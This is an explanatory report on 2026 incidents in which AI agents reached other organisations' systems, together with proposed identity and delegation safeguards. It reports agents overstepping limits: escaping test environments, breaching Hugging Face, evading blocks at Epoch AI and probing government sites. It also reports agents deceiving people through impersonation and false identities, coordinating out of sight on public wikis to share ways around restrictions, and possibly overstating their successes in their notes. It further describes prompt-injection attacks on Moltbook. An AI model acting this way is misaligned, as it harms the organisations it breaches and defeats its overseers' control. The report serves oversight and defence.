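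The host now requires the agents to get approval before they contact people or post on sites meant for humans. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated how much their messages would help. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes one such message, an email in which a Village agent thanked the programmer Rob Pike for his work. Pike did not welcome the email.

The agents don't need approval to contact other AI agents, so an outside agent could pass on a message that the host had refused to approve. According to AI Digest, an outside agent and its human companion helped submit the Village's comment on a US government policy after technical errors blocked the agents' own attempts. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to avoid the approval rule, but a company that restricts whom its agents contact should also restrict what they ask others to send.

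### Moltbook's accounts and security flaws

Moltbook, a discussion forum for agents, opened in January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, the framework behind the six agents that Shapira and colleagues tested. OpenClaw was previously called Moltbot, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). To join, an owner tells an agent to read a file of instructions, and the agent registers itself. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that the site advises agents to return every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote.

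In practice, Moltbook was closer to the open internet than to a shared environment. One site set the rules for everyone, but it admitted almost anyone and checked very little.

*Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a key in the site's public code within minutes. The key gave them full access to the database, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents and about 35,000 email addresses. It also exposed private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI's services. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent.

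The first fix stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive data but still let them edit posts. An attacker could have added hidden instructions to a popular post that agents were already reading. Moltbook closed the remaining holes about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Its founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that this made identities ambiguous. A post from that period could have come from the agent named on it, its owner or a stranger with its token, and even a complete log of posts couldn't show which.

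The count of about 17,000 human owners also came from the database, and it implies an average of roughly 88 agents each. That average may be misleading. Wiz found that one person could register millions of agents with a simple program, and Exame found that by October 2026 only 7.3% of accounts were verified and linked to a human. If most early accounts also had no linked owner, a typical owner had far fewer than 88 agents. The total of 1.5 million still can't be used as a count of independent participants, which is consistent with Douceur's proof that an open system can't reliably tell participants apart without a trusted authority.

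### Hidden instructions in the posts

Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, examined 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first 72 hours, nearly half of all posts at the time. They counted 506 attempted prompt injections, or 2.6% of the sample. One account wrote 60 of them, nearly all identical, telling AI readers to upvote the post and follow a particular account.

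The report's summary adds that one malicious account made 61% of "API injection attempts". That is 17 of the 28 comments containing commands for agents to run, not 61% of the 506 posts. The summary also calls the manipulation effective, but Riegler and Gautam counted attempts and didn't measure how many agents obeyed. Laboratory studies have shown that such instructions can spread between agents, so some of the attempts may have worked.

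*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) found a higher rate, about 10% (13,799 injections in 137,014 items). The two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference doesn't show that attacks increased.

Under the earlier formula, filtering and similar defences are worthwhile at the 2.6% rate if a successful attack does at least about three times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message. At 10%, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times. But many injections on Moltbook were attempts to get little more than an upvote, whereas an injection in a supplier's invoice could redirect a payment. The share of hostile messages is probably also much lower among a firm's regular suppliers.

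OpenClaw users faced another danger from add-ons called "skills", which can run code on their computers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills uploaded within days to the skill-sharing site ClawHub. The fakes posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected users' computers.

### How much people wrote

Some of Moltbook's most popular posts were about AI consciousness or rebellion against humans. The security firm Wiz described the site as largely "humans operating fleets of bots", because the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. The number of owners shows how many people controlled the accounts, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts, since an owner could write a post, suggest a topic or leave the agent to choose one.

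In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate these cases, partly by looking at how regularly each agent posted. Agents on an automatic schedule tend to post at even intervals, while human prompting makes the gaps less regular. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li could then test the approach by comparing posts from the restart, when people were more involved, with posts from other periods.

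Li traced the consciousness posts to agents with clear signs of human involvement. According to Exame, none of the viral phenomena began with an agent that Li classified as clearly autonomous. Of the autonomous agents' comments, 93.8% were replies to a post rather than to another comment. The agents also returned each other's attention far less often than people do on social networks.

Regular timing is good evidence that software is posting, but it doesn't show who chose the subject. A person could tell an agent once to write about consciousness, then leave it to post every hour. Exame found 651 comments that seemed to include instructions or drafts by mistake, such as a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. These comments didn't show who had written the instructions either.

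This uncertainty affects other research on the site. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than four million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found many of the same patterns as in human communities, such as a few participants producing much of the activity. The similarity may come from the agents, from people directing them or from the design of the site. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. That rate strongly suggests automation, but the researchers didn't verify that all the accounts they studied were non-human.

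Whether an agent or its owner wrote a post matters a great deal to anyone using Moltbook as evidence of how agents behave when left alone. It matters less for accountability, because the owner can be answerable for the agent's post either way.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, according to the Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026) reports that the founders were to join Meta's AI research unit and that Meta praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

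Moltbook was still running in October, with 2.92 million registered agents. It now sets posters a puzzle meant to be easy for software and hard for people, though a person can write a program that uses AI to solve it. Exame found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in its sample from June to September, compared with 6% in the early weeks. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, despite a public limit of one post every 30 minutes. The accounts may have had permission, or Moltbook may not have been enforcing the limit.

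Posts about consciousness had become rarer, and posts about building and securing agents more common. One popular topic in September was approvals that should expire, a problem also seen with the purchasing agent that missed its lowered spending limit. Exame couldn't link the changes to Meta's purchase because the sharpest ones came months later.

### What a host can do and what an owner can do

AI Village's host also operates the agents, while Moltbook's host controls only the site where other people's agents interact. The table compares both hosts' powers with those of someone who owns a single agent on Moltbook.

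| Action | AI Village's host | Moltbook | Owner of one Moltbook agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an agent's memory | Any agent's | No, only its activity on the site | Own agent's |
| Change an agent's instructions | Any agent's | No, only the site's rules | Own agent's |
| Remove an agent from the platform | Any agent | Any agent | Own agent |
| Shut an agent down completely | Any agent | No | Own agent |
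| Fix the platform's security | Yes | Yes | No |

When Moltbook reset the tokens, it cut off every agent on the site at once, which no owner could have done. The Chicago exchange's pause during the Flash Crash similarly stopped everyone's trading in E-Mini futures. But Moltbook's reset didn't stop the agents from working elsewhere, and a ban is also weak if the owner can easily register another account.

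A host with access to all its agents' records can still miss problems. AI Village's host has this access, but Binksmith says much of what the agents do goes unexamined. The team has released more than a year of transcripts for other researchers to study.

Even a perfectly configured agent on Moltbook could have had its token exposed. Its owner could have limited the damage by keeping passwords and keys for other services out of the agent's reach, so that it had none to share in private messages. The engineering firm could limit damage in a similar way by giving its purchasing agent a separate account for each marketplace, each with its own spending limit and no access to the firm's other systems.

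## Incidents in which one organisation's agents reached another's systems

In several incidents in 2026, agents reached websites and computers whose owners, unlike Moltbook's, had not invited them and often didn't know whose agents they were. These incidents are the most direct evidence about the open-internet setting.

In most cases, an AI company or a testing organisation had given the agents an exercise, and they went beyond its limits to get a better result. In one case, an attacker deliberately aimed agents at other companies. An operator that discovers its agents have strayed has good reason to stop them and may share its records, but an attacker will do neither. At first, the target may not be able to tell which of the two it is dealing with.

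### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion earlier in the week of the disclosure, using software in which a language model sorts security alerts.

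Hugging Face staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on the company's own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

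Hugging Face could therefore describe in detail what the agents had done, but it didn't know who ran them or which model they used. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. On 8 July, the company's agents left their test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

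On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led it to investigate, but at first nothing connected that activity to Hugging Face.

The companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server's name may already have given it a clue to the operator, but didn't prove who controlled the attack. The match between the companies' findings was much stronger evidence, and it depended on both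 companies' willingness to share them.

OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report, published in August, suggests that this claim was overstated. The activity that triggered OpenAI's alert targeted the company's own infrastructure and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved.

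Hugging Face could fix the security flaws in its own systems and replace stolen credentials, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Even an operator with full authority over its agents may need a reliable list of running copies to stop them all.

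### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

Agent activity then overloaded the internal service, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and restricted access, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

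OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the July intrusion, since the agents later found another way out. But the main failure was in oversight rather than record-keeping, because staff saw agents behaving in ways nobody had intended and didn't treat this as a reason to stop. This failure within a single operator went on to affect another company.

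Outside researchers checked some of OpenAI's account. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. According to METR (2026), the review mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers took no payment, but they received about $400,000 worth of AI model use for free.

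The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The company had little reason to invent details that embarrass it, but an outside review of the same period might have found more.

The incident also involved other organisations. By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that its agents had used and said it was notifying the owners. Even with OpenAI's help, Hugging Face had trouble establishing who was responsible for the outside systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July, saying that the maintainers of the cybersecurity test had not run one of the outside systems involved, which an unknown third party had set up.

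### Messages on other people's websites

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on public websites. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers who found the posts believe the agents had a timed task of looking up facts on the web and were allowed to read websites but not write on them. The agents posted anyway, to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

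The wiki's moderators deleted some of the posts. The researchers think OpenAI staff also discovered the agents' activity, because it plummeted about a day later. The activity ran from 24 May to 22 June, so if the researchers are right, OpenAI knew by late June. The public learned of it only in early September, when the researchers published their findings.

More sites soon turned up, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Two groups of investigators counted 18 and 23 sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher created in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, and link-shortening services at two universities. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters quote Andrew Yoon, who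 counted the 18 sites for the non-profit CivAI, as saying he was almost certain there was more to find.

The investigators linked the sites by identical strings of text, similar usernames, timestamps and the same obscure research questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. Some of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses.

None of these clues is conclusive alone. Anyone can rent computers from Azure or write that an agent belongs to OpenAI, and two companies that run the same public test will give their agents the same questions. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, an index of agent activity that outsiders have found online, lists a case in which models from three other developers tried to get around a US government website's restrictions during public benchmark runs. The clues are much more convincing together. OpenAI responded by stressing that the conduct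 was far less serious than the Hugging Face breach. It did not say how many sites were affected or why it had kept quiet for months.

Outsiders could see only what the agents posted. OpenAI has records of the agents' instructions and written reasoning, which would be far better evidence of why they acted as they did. The public record revealed the behaviour only because the agents wrote on sites that kept old versions of their pages.

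*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported more aggressive behaviour, based on the public records of a web security service. The researchers found three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government site, and signs of agent activity going back to at least 6 March. They could link only some of this activity to OpenAI. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed attempts against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. The researchers found no sign that agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public.

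### A search of 141,000 transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found them by reviewing transcripts of what the models had done in tests. According to BTW Media, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, and the incidents occurred in six of them and affected three organisations.

The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran security tests for Anthropic, had left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached one company's credentials and business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised an application before it stopped.

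A small oversight could direct a test at a real organisation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation with an invented target company whose name matched a real web address. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they tried to get into the real site.

Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until late July, although both could have checked the internet connections beforehand or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. By the definitions of Reid and colleagues, the two companies were jointly deploying the agents, so this was a gap in oversight between partners. The engineering firm could have a similar gap if it and its vendor each assumed that the other was checking the purchasing agent's logs.

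Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need about 11,750 hours, or six years of full-time work, to read them all. Anthropic therefore used AI agents for the search, but the agents missed a whole set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. It contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

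The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search and reports that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before running unreleased models without safeguards. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

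### Three days at the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute noticed a similar problem much sooner. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could find their own tools. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

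The institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute was both the tester and the operator, so it didn't have to work out who had the authority to stop the agents.

In the most serious case, an agent created several false identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code. Using several identities didn't help the agent, because the reviewer could judge the code itself.

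Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, where much of this had happened. The two organisations worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted.

### Forty agents and a message line

On 20 October, about 40 agents looking for administrators' passwords and restricted test records attacked Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, was running the agents on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news report.

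Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The problems didn't exist, and the agents had instructions never to give up. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a report from a Chinese technology site, explains that the company wanted to see whether they would break through safety limits when the task was impossible. The company had not told them to attack Epoch's website or impersonate anyone, but the task made Epoch an obvious place to look for answers.

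Epoch noticed the activity and set up an "agent hotline" that let the agents message its staff. The hotline received 487 messages in three hours. Some agents posed as real Epoch employees, while others claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the data. Over the same period, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy.

The hotline helped staff understand the agents' goals, which could help any target decide what to protect first. It was a poor way to find out who ran the agents, since they were willing to lie about their identity. Epoch learned who ran them the next morning, when Trajectory Labs told it. Trajectory Labs is also the only source for which model the agents used, and Epoch hasn't verified this independently. Any company that sets up a similar hotline should keep the messages away from its own agents to avoid prompt injection.

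The incident continued even after the operator was known. The two organisations agreed to continue the test on a copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. They got past several attempts to block them. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first event. It could have suspended them on the first morning but chose to keep testing.

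Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October, none of which involved access to private data. Trajectory Labs has acknowledged testing without Epoch's consent and relying too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards.

### An attacker's agents at Perplexity

An attacker deliberately used agents against the AI company Perplexity to try to obtain credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models from several developers. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity rileva e blocca furto di token con tool AI* dates the first suspicious accounts to 24 October. Activity was light for more than a week, then jumped on 2 November to about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes.

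Perplexity's own agent platform detected the campaign that day and alerted the security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests*. The attacker had used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 internet addresses, which could have made the campaign look like many unrelated visitors. Perplexity noticed that the accounts shared addresses and email domains, and treated them as one attacker. Perplexity says its defences blocked every attempt.

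Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* reports that Perplexity found the attacker had left more than 10,000 files open to anyone on a server used in the attack. The files showed that the operation ran on Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents for security testing. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours, with up to 14 running at once.

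The files also revealed two other target companies, where the agents had got further. At one they took control of a customer's workspace, and at the other they collected passwords and other secrets over 15 hours. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned both companies on 4 November, while the intrusions were still under way. Perplexity published its account on 2 December.

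Even with the attacker's files, Perplexity couldn't identify the operator. The instructions showed that someone wanted access to two advanced models, but not why. Perplexity also warns that the server was probably only part of a larger operation and that the agents may have overstated their successes in their notes. An investigator who recovers an agent's records still has to check them against the target's logs.

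### Who noticed, who knew and who could act

| Incident | First known to notice | Delay | Who identified the operator | Who could stop the agents | Who received a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | A few days | OpenAI, using evidence from both companies | OpenAI | Hugging Face and owners of other services |
| Messages on wikis | Moderators, and probably OpenAI staff | Unclear, but within about a month | Outside researchers | OpenAI | The public, from the researchers |
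| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Up to seven months | Anthropic | Anthropic and its test partner | The affected organisations |
| AI Security Institute | The institute's security team | Up to three days | The institute | The institute | GitHub, its users and others affected |
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Less than a day | Trajectory Labs | Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | Nine days from the first account | Nobody | The unknown attacker | The two other targets |

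The targets that noticed first were technology organisations facing thousands of requests. This is an encouraging sign that organisations can detect noisy attacks, but it is little evidence that they can detect quiet ones. The posts on the German wiki continued for weeks. A traffic monitor would detect nothing if a broker's agent sent the engineering firm three plausible but dishonest emails.

No target identified the operator on its own. In the confirmed cases, the operator either searched its own records or came forward, and the Perplexity attacker did neither. A scheme for identifying agents might have helped Hugging Face or Epoch find the right company to call, but an attacker could choose not to take part.

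An organisation that blocked the agents protected only itself. The agents that Hugging Face blocked remained active elsewhere until OpenAI acted, and Perplexity had to leave the other two companies to defend themselves.

Private warnings sometimes arrived quickly. Trajectory Labs told Epoch the next morning, and Perplexity warned two companies within two days of detecting the campaign. The engineering firm should publish a contact for such warnings and make sure someone reads them outside working hours. It should also verify them by phone, because an attacker might send a fake warning about stolen passwords.

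### Which incidents become public

These incidents can show what is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because they are the ones that someone discovered, considered serious enough to investigate and chose to publish. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that AI companies often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

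Nearly all the known operators are AI developers or organisations that test AI. They probably have more incidents of this kind, because they run powerful models on hacking exercises with safeguards switched off. But they also keep detailed transcripts and attract researchers who look for problems. A manufacturer whose agent entered a supplier's system might never find out, and would have little reason to publish if it did.

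The two sets of tests with a known number of runs give rates that differ by a factor of roughly 1,900. Agents acted against real targets in ten of the AI Security Institute's 122 runs (8%) and six of Anthropic's 141,006 (0.004%). These rates don't show which organisation was more careful, because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic's figure covers compromised systems across many different tests. Neither rate would apply to a purchasing agent.

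Models may be much safer in ordinary products than in hacking tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The Epoch incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on that result, because Trajectory Labs was using a publicly released model with its provider's safeguards switched on. However, the order never to give up on an impossible task was unusual. A firm that tells its agent to get a server at any price should consider what the agent might do besides spend money.

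Existing collections of incidents have different criteria for inclusion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. That definition would exclude the attack on Perplexity, where the agents pursued the goal their operator had set. Transluce collects activity that outsiders can see online, including a series of newspaper searches whose model and operator are unknown. Adding the two lists wouldn't produce a meaningful total, since some incidents could be counted twice and many would be missing.

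A useful shared record would combine both sides' logs of each incident. Hugging Face and OpenAI could combine theirs only after stolen credentials turned up in both investigations. Companies would also have to report failed attempts and the number of runs without an incident, or nobody could calculate how often incidents occur. They have reasons not to share this information, including embarrassment, legal risk and the danger of teaching attackers, and governments are still working out what to require of them.

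Even full cooperation would not reveal incidents that nobody detected. None of METR's 44 cases involves an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. That could mean agents rarely do this, but an agent that succeeded would also be much less likely to appear on the list.

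## Designs for identity, delegation and records across organisations

OpenAI and Hugging Face could tie the July intrusion to its operator only because both had found the same stolen credentials. Several groups have proposed designs that would routinely let a company tell whose agent it is dealing with, what that agent is allowed to do and what it has done. Most are drafts or partial products, and reviewers have published detailed lists of what is missing.

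Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that training agents to behave well doesn't determine how agents with different owners will deal with each other. They propose shared systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Their proposals include tying an agent to a legal identity, certifying its properties, reporting incidents and reversing its actions. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't show that any of these systems work.

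A single delivery can illustrate most of the problems. The buyer at the engineering firm has ordered servers and authorises the purchasing agent to spend up to $500 on delivery. The purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent to arrange this, and the supplier's agent asks a haulier's agent to collect the servers and charge the engineering firm's freight account. Authority has been delegated three times, and the haulier is about to charge a firm whose buyer it has never dealt with.

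### Proving who runs an agent

The supplier's agent might find the haulier's agent through its A2A agent card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, skills and address, but the provider, the login methods and the signature are optional. A card can therefore meet the standard without naming the company behind the agent.

If the haulier signs its card, the supplier can detect tampering. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that someone who substitutes a card could send requests to a different computer or remove a demand for authentication. Developers who use AG2 have to switch on both signing and checking themselves. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the supplier also needs rules about which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is no longer valid.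 Without such rules, a fraudster could sign a fake card with their own key and pass the check.

A2A leaves most decisions about identity and permission to other systems. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, note that hiding agents' inner workings, as A2A does, makes it easier for companies to work together but harder to verify results or decide who is liable. They list checking agent cards at scale as an open problem.

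Agents that visit ordinary websites need a different method. Engineers are developing one, called Web Bot Auth, through the IETF, an internet standards body. An operator publishes a key on its own domain, and its agent signs each request with the matching secret key. A website can then confirm which operator sent the agent, but not which person the agent is working for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* notes that current bot-detection systems mainly block automation and can't confirm that a person authorised an agent.

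A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others. For example, a trade association could sign a statement that a particular key belongs to a licensed haulier, and a supplier could check the signature without contacting the association. The credential helps only if the supplier recognises the association and trusts its checks.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on these methods and finds the same weakness in all of them. A credential can show who operates an agent, but not what the agent will do next. If a prompt injection takes over the haulier's agent, the agent's credential still passes every check. A hundred copies of the agent can also use the same credential unless it is tied to particular hardware.

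These limits don't yet matter for many companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. In it, 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran agents on shared keys, so their logs may not show which agent acted.

### Narrowing authority at each handoff

Each agent in the delivery should receive no more authority than it needs, and never more than the agent before it had. Security engineers call this scope attenuation.

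| Who passes on authority | Who receives it | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Purchasing agent | Spend up to $500 on delivering this order by Friday |
| Purchasing agent | Supplier's agent | Book one delivery to the firm's address for up to $500 by Friday |
| Supplier's agent | Haulier's agent | Charge up to $480 for a delivery on Thursday |

OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, can already handle a single handoff from a person to an agent. It issues a token, a digital pass that lists what its holder may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends that the token name both the person and the agent. Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax gives the same advice for agents that do a task for one person, in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding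 agents* (2026). The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the log names both. If the agent borrowed the person's login instead, nobody could tell their actions apart.

South and colleagues conclude that existing tools work well inside one organisation but not when agents cross between organisations or act long after a person last gave consent. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, at the third or fourth handoff, which person authorised which agent to do what. For example, a haulier can check that a request came from a supplier's agent, but has to take the supplier's word that the buyer agreed.

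This gap has two causes. First, no widely used token carries a verifiable record of every handoff, although some formats come close. In Biscuit, an open format, each holder can add a signed restriction but can't remove earlier ones. Second, companies lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If the buyer authorised "delivery" and the haulier offers "insured express freight", software can't determine whether the offer falls within the mandate unless both companies define those terms the same way.

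Even a delegation chain that narrows permissions correctly can allow too much. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limiting the combined effect of separate actions as one of the main unsolved problems. For example, a limit of $500 per booking doesn't prevent an agent from making three $500 bookings. Sharing information can create the same problem. A delivery's address, date and value may each be harmless alone, but someone who has all three could use them to plan a theft.

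Until a suitable token exists, the haulier could ask the firm's system to approve each charge to the firm's account. This would replace a chain of three handoffs with one direct check. The supplier would have to reveal which haulier it uses, and it may prefer not to, but the haulier would no longer need to trust the supplier's report of what the buyer wanted.

### Acting for the wrong party

Suppose another customer asks the supplier's agent to send a parcel and charge it to "the usual freight account". The agent has permission to use the engineering firm's account, so it charges the parcel there, and the haulier accepts. This is the confused deputy problem again, in which an agent uses its permission on behalf of someone who lacks it.

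The haulier's records will look normal, because the request came from the right agent with a valid credential. According to TechInformed, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warn in their guidance that such actions may look legitimate in audit logs.

To prevent this, permission has to come with the task. The haulier should require a mandate for this particular parcel, which the other customer can't provide. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking every action when an agent attempts it, because an approval at the start of a job can't cover everything the agent might later decide to do.

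They also treat prompt injection as a form of the same problem. If the supplier's agent reads a hidden instruction in an invoice and obeys it, the invoice's writer is using the authority of whoever gave the agent its task. The check therefore has to consider where the instruction came from as well as who authorised the task. Inside one company, software can track what an agent has read, but the haulier would have to rely on the supplier for that history.

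Some protections create a new confused deputy. A company can keep passwords away from an agent by running a proxy, a separate program that adds the password to each outgoing request. A hijacked agent then has no password to leak, but Thakker warns that a proxy that adds the password to every request will also add it to harmful ones. If all agents share one password behind the proxy, they look identical in the other company's logs. The proxy should therefore identify each agent and allow it to contact only approved addresses.

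### Withdrawing authority

When a buyer lowers a spending limit, one company's agent may miss the change. In the delivery example, a cancellation has to reach two more companies. Suppose the buyer cancels at 10:00, and the purchasing agent checks with the firm's access system every five minutes to see whether its authority is still valid. If each later agent checks with the one before it just as often, the haulier's agent may not find out until 10:15. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 90 actions in that time.

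The firm could issue authority that expires after a few minutes unless the firm renews it. The authority would then end even if a cancellation message got lost, but a short outage at the firm could stop legitimate deliveries. Alternatively, the haulier's agent could check with the firm immediately before it acts. That removes most of the delay before a cancellation takes effect, but the firm's system has to be available whenever any agent in the chain needs it.

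A third option is for the firm to send a notice as soon as it withdraws permission. The OpenID Foundation's CAEP protocol does this by alerting every subscribed service. However, the haulier must have subscribed, and the firm may not know that the supplier chose this haulier. Every handoff would therefore need to register the new agent for these notices. Short-lived authority is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on a complete list of subscribers.

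Companies also need to revoke everything that could restore an agent's access. An agent may hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new short-lived tokens. If the company cancels only the short-lived token, the agent can use the refresh token to get another. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports similar concerns about identities that outlive their agents and unused credentials that attackers can exploit.

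A cancellation doesn't automatically undo what has already happened. If the haulier loaded the servers at 10:02 and received the notice at 10:04, an investigator has to know whether the haulier's authority was valid at 10:02, and a check the next day may not show this. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) therefore recommends that status records include the time at which each change took effect. It also recommends that companies agree beforehand on how cancellation affects earlier actions and what to do if an agent can't check its status. The haulier might rely on a recent check for a cheap delivery, but should probably wait if it is handling a $50,000 shipment.

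### Joining the logs

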